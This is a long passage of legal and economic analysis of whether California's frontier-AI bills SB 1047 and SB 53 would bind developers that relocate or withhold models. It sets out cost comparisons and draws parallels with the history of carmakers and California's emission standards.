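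The developer could also have cited *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's*, a 2015 Ninth Circuit decision. California required residents who resold works of art to pay the artist a royalty, even if the sale took place in New York. The court held that California could not regulate those out-of-state sales. Those sellers at least lived in California, so a Texas company with no address or customers there would have had an even stronger objection. *Ross* has since made courts less willing to strike down laws for their effects in other states, but the royalty law regulated the out-of-state sales directly.

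Finally, the developer would have argued that California's training rules would in practice become national rules. A farmer can raise some pigs for California and others for the rest of the country, but training a model twice, once with California's precautions and once without, would be enormously expensive. The maximum penalty also depended on the full cost of the computing power used to train the model, no matter how few of its users lived in California.

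xAI, a frontier developer, made a similar argument against another state's AI law when it sued Colorado in April 2026 over a law against algorithmic discrimination. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) reports that xAI said the law regulated conduct outside Colorado because it applied to any AI system that affected even one Colorado resident, wherever the system was developed or used. The argument would have fitted SB 1047 better, because the bill's literal text did not require that any Californian be affected. But the argument is one side's claim in a lawsuit, and the US Department of Justice, which joined the case against Colorado, based its own complaint on equal protection.

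California's best reply would have been to give up the bill's most extreme applications, such as regulating a model built in Texas for Texans, and defend its application to models offered to Californians. For those models, the comparison with pork works well. A farmer in Iowa builds the pens before the pork reaches California, just as a developer in Texas writes its safety protocol before Californians use the model. In both cases the state wants to control how a company makes a product that it will sell in California, and the company can avoid the rule by selling elsewhere.

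The state's case is still weaker here because SB 1047, unlike the pork law voters approved, was not written as a ban on sales. But courts prefer to read a law narrowly if the alternative is to strike it down, and the bill contained a severability clause, so if a court had found some applications unconstitutional, the others would have survived. A challenge by a company with customers in California would probably have narrowed SB 1047 rather than struck it down entirely.

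The cost argument had somewhat better prospects than the result in *Ross* suggests. Under a test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can strike down an even-handed state law if its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. The pork producers lost on this test by one vote. Five of the nine justices thought they had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, but one of the five, Amy Coney Barrett, voted against them because she did not believe judges could weigh economic costs against a moral objection to cruelty.

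The benefits of SB 1047 were more comparable to its costs, since both included large sums of money. A court might therefore have been willing to weigh them against each other. The developer could still have lost, because judges would have been reluctant to call the cost of a safety protocol clearly excessive when the state was trying to prevent mass casualties.

### Could a company have used a subsidiary?

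A developer might also have tried to leave on paper, by setting up a small company in Nevada to train the model and keeping a separate company in California to sell it. Only the Nevada company would have done the training, and it might have had too little money to pay a penalty.

SB 1047's rule on joint liability for affiliated companies targeted such arrangements. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) described the rule as "anticipating potential corporate shell games".

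The bill's definition of a "person" might also have helped the state, because it included a group of persons acting in concert. If the California parent company paid for the training, supplied the engineers and sold the result, the Attorney General could have argued that the whole group was the developer, and that the bill's duties therefore applied directly to the parent.

The rule would have made sham departures risky, but neither clause was aimed at ordinary relocation. A wealthy company that moved its whole business to Texas would not have been using a subsidiary to avoid liability, and its structure would not have stopped the state from collecting a penalty. The rule also could not have given California's courts power that the Constitution denied them.

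### Five ways of leaving

The table applies these rules to five cases in which a company leaves California or withholds its models. In the first, the company moves its headquarters but keeps training models in California.

| What the developer does | Duties before training | Limits on use and release | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves its headquarters but keeps selling in California | Apply | Apply | High |
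| Also moves its training and staff, but keeps selling | Probably apply to models offered in California | Apply to release in California | High for release, moderate for training |
| Withholds models from Californians but keeps its headquarters and research offices there | Probably apply | Apply to use in the California offices; probably apply to release elsewhere | Fairly high |
| Keeps no users, staff or offices in California | Probably do not apply | Probably do not apply | Fairly high |
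| Publishes an open-weight model from elsewhere, and Californians download it | Doubtful if the company has no other ties to California | Text covers the release; the state may be unable to enforce it | Low |

In the first case, the company gains almost nothing. It escapes general jurisdiction, but it still trains and sells in California, so the state can connect nearly any claim to something the company does there. Changing only its state of incorporation would achieve even less.

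Moving the training and staff as well would have brought two benefits. The company could have contested the bill's pre-training duties with some chance of success. And if California banned a model's release, the company could probably have kept selling it in the other 49 states, as long as it withheld the model from Californians. A California court can order a company based in the state to stop releasing a model anywhere, but it would probably have limited an order against a Texas company to California.

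In the third case, a developer keeps its San Francisco headquarters but withholds its model from Californian customers. This would have been a poor strategy under the bill, because the developer could have lost all of those customers and still kept nearly all of its duties. Its headquarters gives the state general jurisdiction over it. Its researchers plan the training in California, and its programmers may use the finished model there in their daily work, which the bill treated as requiring the same safety assessment as a public release. The state's claim would have been weakest for a model trained in Texas and sold only abroad, but even then the company would have decided in California to release it.

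The fourth case is complete departure, which Wiener acknowledged in his letter as a way out. If the company has no dealings with California, the state has no obvious basis for suing it, even if someone later uses the model to harm Californians. The US Supreme Court held in *Walden v. Fiore* (2014) that an injury to a state's residents does not by itself give that state's courts jurisdiction over the person who caused it.

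Withdrawing completely from the California market would have been difficult, however, because developers also sell access to their models to companies that build them into their own products. If a New York software firm used the model to serve customers in San Diego, California could argue that the developer had knowingly supplied the California market. To avoid this, the developer would have had to block Californians from its own service and make its business customers do the same.

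Open-weight models are the least certain case because the developer may not know who downloads them. The bill covered making a model available for "foreseeably public" use, which fits publication on the open internet. Meta has its headquarters in California, so uploading the files from a server abroad would have made no difference. If a laboratory in China or France did no business in California, the state would have had to show that downloads there were more than a side effect of worldwide publication. A free file on another company's website is a weaker connection to California than Shopify's dealings with Briskin, though a licence form that asked for the user's location, or paid support for Californian customers, would have strengthened it.

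Even if the state won, it might not have been able to collect the penalty abroad. Courts in other US states must normally honour a valid California judgment, but foreign courts often refuse to enforce another government's fines. Blocking downloads from California would not have helped the laboratory much, because anyone elsewhere could have copied the files and republished them.

### The same question under SB 53

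SB 53 leaves the same gap, but the gap matters less because a developer in Texas can meet the publication duties by posting one framework and one set of reports on its website, without changing how it trains a model for customers in other states. That makes it hard to argue that the act burdens interstate trade excessively. A challenger might do better to argue that the act violates free speech, which was one of xAI's arguments against Colorado's disclosure rules.

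A company that left California but still sold to Californians would remain subject to the act, for the same reasons as under SB 1047. A company that stayed would be subject to the act even if it withheld a model, because a large developer's duties to maintain a safety framework and to report to the state on internal use do not depend on selling to Californians.

The heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, counting worldwide revenue and that of affiliates. A company therefore cannot avoid them by moving its training into a subsidiary with little revenue, and giving up its Californian sales would work only if that brought the total below the threshold.

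The act is weakest against small developers based abroad. If a foreign developer below the revenue threshold publishes an open-weight frontier model without the required transparency report, the act provides no fine.

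## When would leaving or withholding cost less than complying?

For a large developer with many paying customers in California, leaving the state would almost always have cost more than complying with SB 1047. The lost profit would have been many times what the company would have spent on audits, paperwork and the occasional fine. Leaving could have made sense for a developer that earned little in California or saw a real chance of owing tens of billions of dollars because of the bill.

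### Four options

A developer facing a law like SB 1047 can comply, relocate and keep selling in California, withhold its models from Californians and keep its offices, or both relocate and withhold. Four yearly amounts decide which option is cheapest:

- F is the cost of complying.
- L is the expected liability that the law adds, meaning each possible penalty or award multiplied by its probability.
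- R is the profit from customers in California.
- M is the cost of working somewhere else, with the one-off expense of the move spread over several years.

Suppose that either sales or offices in California bring a developer under the law, which is roughly how SB 1047 would probably have worked. The options then cost:

| Option | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Comply | F + L |
| Relocate and keep selling | F + L + M |
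| Withhold and keep the offices | F + L + R |
| Relocate and withhold | R + M |

A developer that only relocates or only withholds still has to comply, so it bears the cost of moving or of losing its Californian customers on top of the cost of compliance. Doing both is cheaper than complying only when the cost of compliance (F + L) is greater than the combined cost of moving and losing those customers (R + M).

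M could also be negative, since Texas, for example, has lower rents and no personal income tax. But a company that would save money by moving has a reason to move with or without the law.

### A worked example

A hypothetical developer has revenue of $20 billion a year, half of it from the United States. If Californians account for 14 percent of the U.S. revenue, close to the state's share of the national economy, they provide $1.4 billion. If half of that is profit, R is $700 million.

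The relevant profit margin is revenue minus the cost of serving those customers. It excludes training costs because the developer would still train the model for everyone else. A margin of 50 percent is plausible. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), a study of how European AI rules might spread, cites venture capitalists who put the average AI company's margin at 50 to 60 percent.

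Assume F is $20 million and a developer has a 10 percent chance each year of a $100 million fine, the most SB 1047 allowed for a first harmful violation on a $1 billion training run. L is then $10 million, so complying costs $30 million a year. Leaving costs $700 million plus M, which is more than 23 times as much even if the move itself is free.

Fines alone could not change this result. Even if a developer paid the $300 million maximum penalty for a repeat violation every year, it would lose less than by giving up California.

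Damages could reverse it, because SB 1047 set no upper limit on them. Suppose the bill also created some chance, p, that the developer would have to pay $50 billion after a disaster. With M at zero, leaving breaks even when:

20 million + 10 million + (p × 50 billion) = 700 million

The solution is an annual risk of about 1.3 percent, or one such award every 75 years. If moving cost $100 million a year, the risk would have to be about 1.5 percent. A developer that thought the risk was this high would be agreeing with much of what the bill's supporters believed about the danger of its models.

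All of this assumes that SB 1047 would still have applied to a developer that left the state. Ramaswamy, Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer, believed that it would not. If he was right, a developer could relocate, keep its Californian customers and stop complying, so R would drop out of the comparison. Relocating would then cost less than complying whenever M was less than F + L, which is $30 million in the example. Whether the law would still have applied therefore affects the result more than the exact cost of compliance does.

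### Only added liability counts

A developer whose model helped cause a disaster could face lawsuits even without SB 1047. Under ordinary negligence law, victims can sue a company that failed to take reasonable care, and they can do so in its new home state if it has left California. The Legislature also wrote SB 1047 to preserve existing duties and remedies. Leaving would not remove this existing liability, so it does not belong in L.

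Suppose the example developer faces a 1.5 percent yearly chance of a disaster that does $50 billion of damage. Without the bill, a court would make it pay in 80 percent of such cases, and with the bill in 90 percent. Its expected damages are then $600 million a year without the bill, which it would face even if it moved to Texas, and $675 million with it. The bill therefore adds $75 million. With another $30 million for compliance and fines, complying costs $105 million, compared with at least $700 million for leaving. Counting the full $675 million as a cost of complying would bring the total to $705 million and make leaving seem cheaper.

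How much liability SB 1047 would have added is disputed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Guide to SB 1047* that transparency was the bill's main addition to existing law, which would make L small. Opponents can answer that negligence law is uncertain for AI. Victims might struggle to show that a developer was responsible for what a criminal did with its model, and courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases. The bill would have let the Attorney General seek damages under a statute written for such cases, using the developer's test records and audit reports as evidence. If negligence claims would usually have failed, most of the liability under the bill would have been new.

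### The risk of a banned release

The table treats L as the same before and after a move, which is not quite right. A Californian ban on a Texas company's model would probably have applied only in California, so relocating would have protected the developer's sales elsewhere. This is the best financial reason to relocate while continuing to sell in California.

At the same margin, the example developer makes a profit of $10 billion a year worldwide, $9.3 billion of it outside California. Suppose that moving costs $100 million a year. If a California order could stop all the developer's sales for a year, moving would pay once the chance of such an order exceeded about 1.1 percent. An order would more likely have covered one new model while older ones stayed on sale. If that model brought in a quarter of the profit, the chance would have to exceed 4.3 percent for moving to pay.

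A developer could have worried about a release ban without expecting a disaster, since the state only had to show an unreasonable risk of one. SB 53 has no such ban, so it removes this reason to relocate.

### What compliance might cost

Published estimates of what SB 1047 would have cost a frontier developer are hard to find. The nearest substitute concerns New York's RAISE Act. Like SB 1047, the mid-2025 version of that bill, which the state later softened, required outside audits and restricted the release of unreasonably risky models.

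Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a critic of the bill, asked several AI language models to read it and estimate how many hours of work a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year (Rinehart, 2025, *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*).

Officials used an average wage of $56.40 an hour to estimate the cost of California privacy rules, according to AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*. At that wage, even 2,810 hours of work would cost only about $158,000. If outside lawyers did all the work at $1,000 an hour, it would cost $2.8 million, about a seventh of the $20 million assumed for F.

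This evidence is weak because language models produced the numbers and no company's accounts support them. Counting hours of work also leaves out auditors' fees, the computing power used in testing, stronger security and, above all, delay. The example developer makes about $27 million a day in worldwide profit, so if delays from compliance cost it 25 days of profit a year, that alone would make leaving break even. A delay usually postpones income rather than eliminating it, but a developer that falls behind a rival may lose customers permanently.

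Rinehart took the wide range of answers as a sign that the cost of compliance was unpredictable. That uncertainty could matter to a small company, but for a large one both ends of the range are tiny compared with R. *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (2025) gives his similarly modest estimate for AB 1018, another California proposal, which would have regulated automated decisions: $2 million to $6 million per company over a decade.

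Siegmann and Anderljung give a much higher estimate, writing that the EU's proposed AI Act could add regulatory costs of up to 17 percent of the investment in a "high-risk" system, such as software for hiring staff. For a $1 billion training run, that would be $170 million, still well below R. But both this cost and the expected fine would grow with spending on training. If R stayed the same, leaving would break even at about $3.9 billion of training a year.

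A company with $20 billion in revenue could plausibly spend that much. But the 17 percent rate is probably unrealistically high, because most of the cost of training a frontier model is computing power, and a safety protocol does not grow in proportion to the computing bill.

F, like L, should include only what the law adds. A developer that already tests its models for weapons risks and guards their parameters against theft would keep doing so in Texas. F should also exclude work that other states require. New York's final law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) finds that the law covers essentially the same developers as SB 53 if they develop, deploy or operate their models at least partly in New York. A developer that left California but kept its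 New York customers would therefore save only the cost of what California alone requires. To save more, it would have to give up its New York customers too, which would increase R.

### Small and open-weight developers

The result is less clear for a small developer, because many compliance costs are fixed. A company with $100 million in revenue still has to write a protocol and hire an auditor. With the large developer's margin and share of Californian customers, it would earn $3.5 million a year in the state. A 10 percent chance of the maximum first fine on a $100 million training run would make L $1 million. The small company's decision then depends on F, as the table shows. All figures in the table are hypothetical.

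| Developer | F + L | R | Complete exit pays if M is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, sells subscriptions | $30 million | $700 million | Never, unless moving saves money |
| Small, F of $0.3 million | $1.3 million | $3.5 million | Never, unless moving saves money |
| Small, F of $5 million | $6 million | $3.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Open-weight, few paying users | $30 million | $5 million | $25 million |
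| Large, under SB 53 | $20.1 million | $700 million | Never, unless moving saves money |

Few companies would have been in the third row, since SB 1047 applied only to those that spent $100 million on computing power for one model. Large damages would also have been less of a threat to a small company than to a large one, because a company can lose no more than it owns and its investors normally lose only their stake.

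The open-weight developer in the fourth row trains a $1 billion model but earns little from its users. It has almost no Californian profit to lose, so it has the strongest financial reason to leave. However, it cannot be sure that leaving would end its duties while Californians can still download its model. If the chance were only 50 percent, the developer would save $15 million on average, and M would have to be below $10 million for leaving to cost less than complying.

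The developer could limit its liability for other people's copies of its model more cheaply by keeping the parameters private than by moving. It earns little from publishing them, so it would lose little revenue by stopping, although it might lose influence and outside help with its software. The numbers therefore support Lofgren's prediction about open models more than her prediction about companies leaving.

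R also depends on what the company would have to give up to avoid the duties. If a court adopted Wiener's test, any business in California would trigger them, so a diversified company such as Meta or Google would have to stop selling advertising there as well as withhold its model. Under a narrower reading, it could keep the advertising. Under either reading, it would also have to leave its headquarters.

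Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* reports that SB 53 caps each fine at $1 million and does not make developers liable for what others do with their models, so L is close to zero in the last row. Even with F left at $20 million, a high estimate for a disclosure law, a developer would have to face about 680 maximum fines a year for leaving to break even.

### Why companies may apply a strict rule everywhere

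A company that decides to keep its Californian customers must then choose whether to follow California's rule only for them or for all its customers.

David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, studied this choice in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. His argument, as restated in Vogel and Kagan's *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, is that trade can make national regulation stricter under certain circumstances, though critics of globalisation expected freer trade to weaken it. Vogel called this the California effect. Producers outside a large, wealthy market must meet its standards to sell there. Once they have paid to do so, they lose little if other places adopt the same standards, and they may even lobby for them so that their rivals bear the same costs.

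He contrasted it with the "Delaware effect", in which states compete for company registrations by offering lenient corporate law. Because a company can move its registration on paper but can't move its customers, strict rules about who may buy a product should spread more easily than strict rules about where a company does its work.

The evidence that strict rules spread is mixed. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* (Perkins and Neumayer, 2012) found that countries with more imports and more multinational companies tended to have stricter car emission standards, as Vogel's account predicts. But *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) found that California had at best a minor influence on what other American states spent on reducing pollution of all kinds between 1977 and 1994. Strict rules may spread more easily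 for cars than for other sources of pollution.

SB 1047 both limited the release of models and imposed duties on developers before training. A developer could have moved the researchers and computers involved in training out of California, but not the customers affected by the release limits. Because the training duties would probably have applied to any model offered in California, moving the researchers would have achieved little. Vogel's California effect therefore describes the bill better than the Delaware effect does.

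Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, extended Vogel's account in a 2012 article, *The Brussels Effect*. She argued that the EU could set rules for much of the world without anyone else's agreement. *The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021) lists five conditions for this influence. The regulator needs a large consumer market, the institutions to enforce its rules, and the political will to make them strict. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away. Companies must also find it impractical or too expensive to run separate versions of the product.

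Bradford thinks only the EU currently meets all five conditions on a global scale. California meets them unevenly for frontier AI. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that a market's absolute size determines whether companies stay, while its relative size affects whether they extend its rules to customers elsewhere. California's market is large enough to keep the example developer in the state, but it provides only 7 percent of the company's worldwide revenue. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of the global AI market at 15 percent or more. By their reasoning, California has less power than Europe to change products worldwide.

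The state's ability to enforce such rules is unproven. Skilled regulators can lower the cost of compliance by clarifying what companies must do, but SB 1047 left much of that to courts and to a board that did not yet exist. California's political will has also been limited, since Newsom vetoed the stricter bill. If companies follow the strictest rule they face, New York may influence them more than California does on some points. For example, New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days, so a developer that operates in both states may find it simplest to always meet the shorter deadline.

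Bradford's fourth condition exposes the main weakness in the supporters' case. She argues that capital can leave but consumers stay where they are. AI researchers and computing power are more like capital. Siegmann and Anderljung warn that a law regulating research and development directly, whether or not the product reached the local market, would provoke a bigger response. They expect that research would probably move out, taking talent with it and weakening local clusters. Read literally, SB 1047 would have been such a law, which is another reason for the narrower reading that ties the training duties to models offered in California.

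### Which parts of an AI system a company can divide

Bradford's last condition is about divisibility, and she describes legal, technical and economic obstacles to running separate versions for different markets. Companies cannot complete a global merger in only some countries, for instance, and separate versions are sometimes technically possible but too expensive.

Siegmann and Anderljung apply this idea to AI by asking how early in development the two versions have to split, which they call forking. If the versions fork early, the company has to do much of the work twice, while a late fork, such as a different notice on the screen, costs little. They give the example of Tesla, which used a software update to reduce what its driver-assistance system could do in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

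Training a frontier model is the hardest step to split by jurisdiction. Requirements for security, shutdown capability and a safety protocol apply to the whole training run, so making both a compliant and a non-compliant version would mean paying for the computing power twice. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate that the language model GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million, so it applied to the models most expensive to duplicate.

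Safeguards added after training are easier to vary by state. A company can fine-tune a second copy of the model or filter its answers differently, though it then has to test and maintain two versions. Access is the easiest to vary, because the developer can estimate a visitor's location from an internet address, check the billing address, or ask customers where they live. Geofencing will make some mistakes, and Californians can disguise their location, but the software costs very little compared with a training run.

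SB 53's published frameworks and transparency reports should spread easily beyond California. Developers hardly need separate versions for the state, because a document on a website is available to everyone. Similarly, Brannon and Kemp (2021) report that manufacturers treated the requirements of a California disclosure law for consumer products as national standards and prepared to make all their products for the American market accordingly.

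A developer of open-weight models cannot use a late fork effectively, because other people can republish its files.

Geofencing costs little to build, but a company that geofences its main product loses all of R. If the law creates a problem for only one new feature, the company can withhold that feature and keep selling everything else. R is then the feature's extra profit, which may be small, and F + L is whatever the feature adds to the company's costs. Companies should therefore withhold individual features far more readily than whole services, provided that withholding ends the duty, which it mostly would not have done under SB 1047.

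### What it costs to move

M is the hardest of the four amounts to estimate, and the rent on new offices is a minor part of it. A developer that moves has to persuade its staff to come, replace those who refuse, and keep its research going in the meantime. If the disruption reduced worldwide profit by 1 percent, the example developer would lose $100 million a year, more than three times F + L.

Staff are hard to replace in places where few people do similar work. The economist Enrico Moretti found in a 2021 study that American inventors produced more and better patents after they moved to cities with more inventors in their field. Patents are a crude measure of AI research, because companies publish much of it or keep it secret, but the reasons for the gain probably apply to AI research too. People learn from one another, and employers can find unusual specialists without asking them to relocate.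 Investors also matter, particularly to young companies that need money every year or two, and AI investment is concentrated in the Bay Area.

California law may have helped to create this concentration. The state refuses to enforce almost all noncompete agreements, which bar employees from joining a competitor after they leave. Ronald Gilson, a law professor at Stanford and Columbia, argued in 1999 that this rule helped Silicon Valley overtake Route 128, the technology district around Boston, where courts enforced the agreements. Engineers in California could change jobs freely and took their know-how with them. Each employer would have preferred to keep its own staff while hiring from the others, so employers were unlikely to give up noncompetes voluntarily, but they all benefited when the state banned them.

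Later studies support parts of this argument. In 2006 the economists Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer found that college-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters outside California. The rate was similarly high in other Californian computer clusters, which suggests that state law, and not only the valley's culture, played a role. But in other industries, Californians did not change jobs unusually often.

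Michigan came closer to an experiment when it began to allow noncompetes in 1985, apparently by accident, after legislators repealed an older statute. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming reported in 2009 that inventors there became less likely to change employers, relative to inventors in comparable states. In 2015 Marx and Fleming, with Jasjit Singh, found that the change also led inventors to leave Michigan for states that did not enforce noncompetes. These studies show that noncompetes affect where inventors work, but not how much of Silicon Valley's success came from California's ban on them.

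The ban has two opposite effects on a developer thinking of leaving California. In Texas, where courts enforce reasonable noncompetes, the developer could make it harder for rivals to hire its staff, which lowers M. But it could not use a noncompete to stop its Californian researchers from refusing to move and joining a competitor nearby. Losing a few of the people who know how to train its next model could cost it more than years of compliance. This risk is greatest during the move itself, so M is probably high for an established frontier developer.

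### New companies and the next hire

M is much lower for a company that does not exist yet. A founder with no staff or lease can start in Austin as easily as in San Francisco, except that investors and colleagues would be harder to find there. Siegmann and Anderljung similarly argue that because moving an existing factory is so expensive, added costs under the EU's AI Act are more likely to affect where companies build new ones. They also suggest that large companies with compliance departments may keep investing while small and medium-sized ones cut back, although they find the evidence from Europe's privacy law weak and inconclusive.

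This is a better argument for innovation flight than a prediction that OpenAI or Anthropic would leave, but it is incomplete. A new company would have had no duties under SB 1047 until it trained a model costing more than $100 million. By then, a founder who had chosen Austin would probably want Californian customers, and selling to them would bring the duties. Choosing Austin would save F + L only if the company also gave up those sales.

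An established developer that hires its next hundred engineers in Seattle would save nothing on its present compliance bill, because it would still have offices and customers in California. But leaving later would be cheaper, because a company with half of its researchers elsewhere has less to move. That could be worth paying for if the developer expects California to pass much harsher laws, and the cost is small because it can move one team at a time. This loss to California would be hard to detect, since the developer would keep its headquarters in San Francisco while growing faster in other places.

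## Did carmakers leave or withhold vehicles when California set emission standards?

No major carmaker has stopped selling cars in California because of the state's emission standards, but carmakers have withheld some vehicles from the state. They offered almost no new diesel cars there from about 2004 to 2008, and in 2024 and 2025 truck makers limited how many diesel trucks they supplied. More often, manufacturers redesigned the vehicle or persuaded regulators to weaken or postpone the rule.

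California's emission standards apply to vehicles sold in the state, wherever the company builds them, so a carmaker could not escape them by moving a factory or head office. This history is therefore evidence of whether companies withhold products, but not much evidence of whether they relocate.

| Episode | What companies did with the product | What happened to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaust limits for 1966 models | Redesigned it, a year earlier than they had said they could | Took effect |
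| Catalytic converters, 1975 | Redesigned it; later dropped some engines in California | Federal deadline slipped by years; California kept a stricter interim limit |
| Zero-emission mandate, 1990 | Delayed it; built small numbers of electric cars, mostly for lease | California relaxed it repeatedly |
| Diesel cars, about 2004 to 2008 | Withheld them, then brought them back redesigned (Volkswagen cheated) | Stayed in force |
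| Greenhouse gas limits, 2009 to 2016 | Redesigned the cars | Started late, then gave way to similar national rules |
| Diesel trucks, 2024 and 2025 | Withheld some of them | California relaxed it, then Congress moved to cancel it |

### The federal waiver

In 1967 Congress barred the states from setting emission standards for new vehicles but made an exception for California, which already had its own. Under Section 209 of the Clean Air Act, California must determine that its standards, taken together, protect the public at least as well as the federal ones, and then ask the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver.

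According to EPA's *Vehicle Emissions California Waivers and Authorizations*, the agency can refuse California a waiver only if it finds that the state's determination was arbitrary, that the state does not need the standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that the standards conflict with Section 202(a), which requires regulators to allow time for new technology and consider its cost. Refusals are rare. According to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025), EPA has received more than 100 requests since 1967; it denied one in 2008 and withdrew one waiver in 2019. Both decisions concerned greenhouse gases, and later administrations reversed them.

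Section 177 of the same act lets other states adopt California's standards without EPA's permission. Those states must copy the standards exactly and give carmakers at least two years' notice. They also may not do anything that would force a company to build a "third vehicle" (the act's term). A carmaker therefore never has to design for more than two sets of rules, one for "federal cars" and one for "California cars".

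The Congressional Research Service found that 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards as of spring 2025, though it noted that the legal position was disputed in some states, such as Virginia. Together with California, they accounted for 39.7 percent of new car and light truck registrations and 25.4 percent of new heavy vehicles. Dow (2026), in *Vehicle emissions fight score update*, put the number of adopting states at 16 in September 2026.

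These states make it much more expensive for a carmaker to refuse to build cars to California's standards. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) writes those standards. Its *States that have Adopted California's Vehicle Standards under Section 177* (2022) lists California alone at 11.0 percent of new light vehicle sales. Not every state has adopted every standard, so any one rule usually covers less than 40 percent of the market.

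### The 1970s warnings and the catalytic converter

Before the federal act existed, California had already caught the carmakers exaggerating how long they needed to install exhaust controls. A 1960 state law required the controls on new cars starting about a year after the state certified at least two workable devices. *Pollution and Policy*, a 1977 history by James Krier and Edmund Ursin, recounts that the carmakers told the state in early 1964 that they could not be ready before the 1967 models. That June the state certified four devices made by independent companies. Within weeks the carmakers, who would otherwise have had to buy those devices, announced that they could fit their own controls to the 1966 models. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused them of conspiring for years to hold back pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it.

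Carmakers next warned about the federal Clean Air Act of 1970, which required them to cut emissions of carbon monoxide and unburned fuel by 90 percent by the 1975 model year. Lee Iacocca, then a senior Ford executive, warned that the bill could stop all car production after 1 January 1975. In 1972 Ernest Starkman, a vice president of General Motors, told EPA that the company's entire production could conceivably halt if it fitted every 1975 model with a catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust pipe that turns much of the pollution into less harmful gases.

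EPA at first refused to postpone the deadline. In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a federal appeals court told it to reconsider, partly because the economic damage would be great if the agency was wrong about the technology. EPA then gave the industry another year and set interim limits for 1975 that were stricter in California than elsewhere, so that carmakers would have to introduce converters there first and could learn from a smaller market.

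No carmaker stopped production or left California. General Motors fitted catalytic converters to nearly all its 1975 cars nationwide, partly because converters let engineers tune the engines to use less fuel. About 85 percent of new American cars had converters that year. Volvo introduced the more advanced three-way converter in California on its 1977 models.

The carmakers had been wrong about the converter but partly right about the timetable. After further postponements, they did not have to meet the original limits for unburned fuel and carbon monoxide until the 1980 and 1981 models. Congress also loosened the planned limit for nitrogen oxides, another ingredient of smog. Nobody knows what would have happened if the government had enforced the 1975 deadline.

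Californians also lost some choice. Through the late 1970s, carmakers left certain combinations of engine and transmission out of their California range because certifying each one cost money. Chevrolet, for example, still sold the 1980 Corvette in California, but with a smaller engine than buyers elsewhere could get, because it withheld the version that would have been expensive to adapt.

### The 1990 zero-emission mandate

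In 1990 CARB ordered the seven largest carmakers in the state to make 2 percent of their California sales zero-emission vehicles by 1998, 5 percent by 2001 and 10 percent by 2003. In practice this meant battery-electric cars. The companies argued that batteries were too heavy and expensive and that few people would buy the cars.

In 1995, an expert panel appointed by CARB largely agreed with carmakers about the timing, concluding that advanced batteries would not be ready for mass production by 1998. The next year, CARB dropped the requirements for 1998 to 2002. In exchange, the carmakers agreed to put a few thousand electric cars on the road as a demonstration and to sell cleaner gasoline cars nationwide earlier than federal law could have required.

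General Motors, DaimlerChrysler and several dealers sued over the 10 percent requirement for 2003, and a federal judge blocked the rule in 2002. CARB rewrote it in 2003 so that companies could comply mostly with hybrids and very clean gasoline cars. General Motors had built about 1,100 EV1 electric cars, which it leased but did not sell. It then took the cars back and destroyed most of them.

California regulators withdrew their rule before carmakers had to decide whether to withhold gasoline cars from the state. This part of the record most weakens the case for SB 1047. The bill's supporters can truthfully say that carmakers stayed in California, but a company has no reason to leave over a rule that regulators withdraw.

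### Diesel cars disappear and return

California's next emission standards, which began to take effect with the 2004 models, held diesel cars to the same nitrogen oxide limit as gasoline cars. Diesel engines produce more nitrogen oxides, and the equipment to remove them did not work well with the high-sulfur fuel then on sale.

Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz, the main sellers of diesel cars in the United States, responded to California's emission standards by withholding new diesels from California and four states that had copied its rules: New York, Massachusetts, Maine and Vermont. Both companies kept selling diesels in most of the country and gasoline cars in all five states. Large diesel pickups, which fell under different limits, also stayed on sale.

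Californians could not easily go to Nevada to buy new models that weren't sold in California, because California generally refuses to register an out-of-state car with fewer than 7,500 miles on it unless the car meets California's emission standards. Some buyers waited for nearly new diesels to pass that mileage and then imported them.

Diesel cars returned with the 2009 models, after refiners had switched to low-sulfur fuel and manufacturers had developed better exhaust treatment. California had not relaxed its limit. For a few years this looked like the ideal outcome, with companies withholding a product only until they had redesigned it to comply.

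In September 2015, EPA announced that Volkswagen had programmed about 482,000 of these cars to turn on their full pollution controls only during official tests. On the road, they emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Other manufacturers sold diesels that complied, so the standard was achievable, but Volkswagen, which sold the most diesel cars, had failed to meet it at a price it was willing to pay. When a product returns to the market, regulators still have to check that it complies, which is one argument for the independent audits that SB 1047 would have required.

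### Green Mountain Chrysler v. Crombie

The carmakers made their most detailed prediction of withdrawal under oath in a federal court in Vermont. California had adopted the country's first greenhouse gas limits for cars, and about a dozen states, including Vermont, copied them. General Motors, DaimlerChrysler, two trade associations and some local dealers sued Vermont on 18 November 2005.

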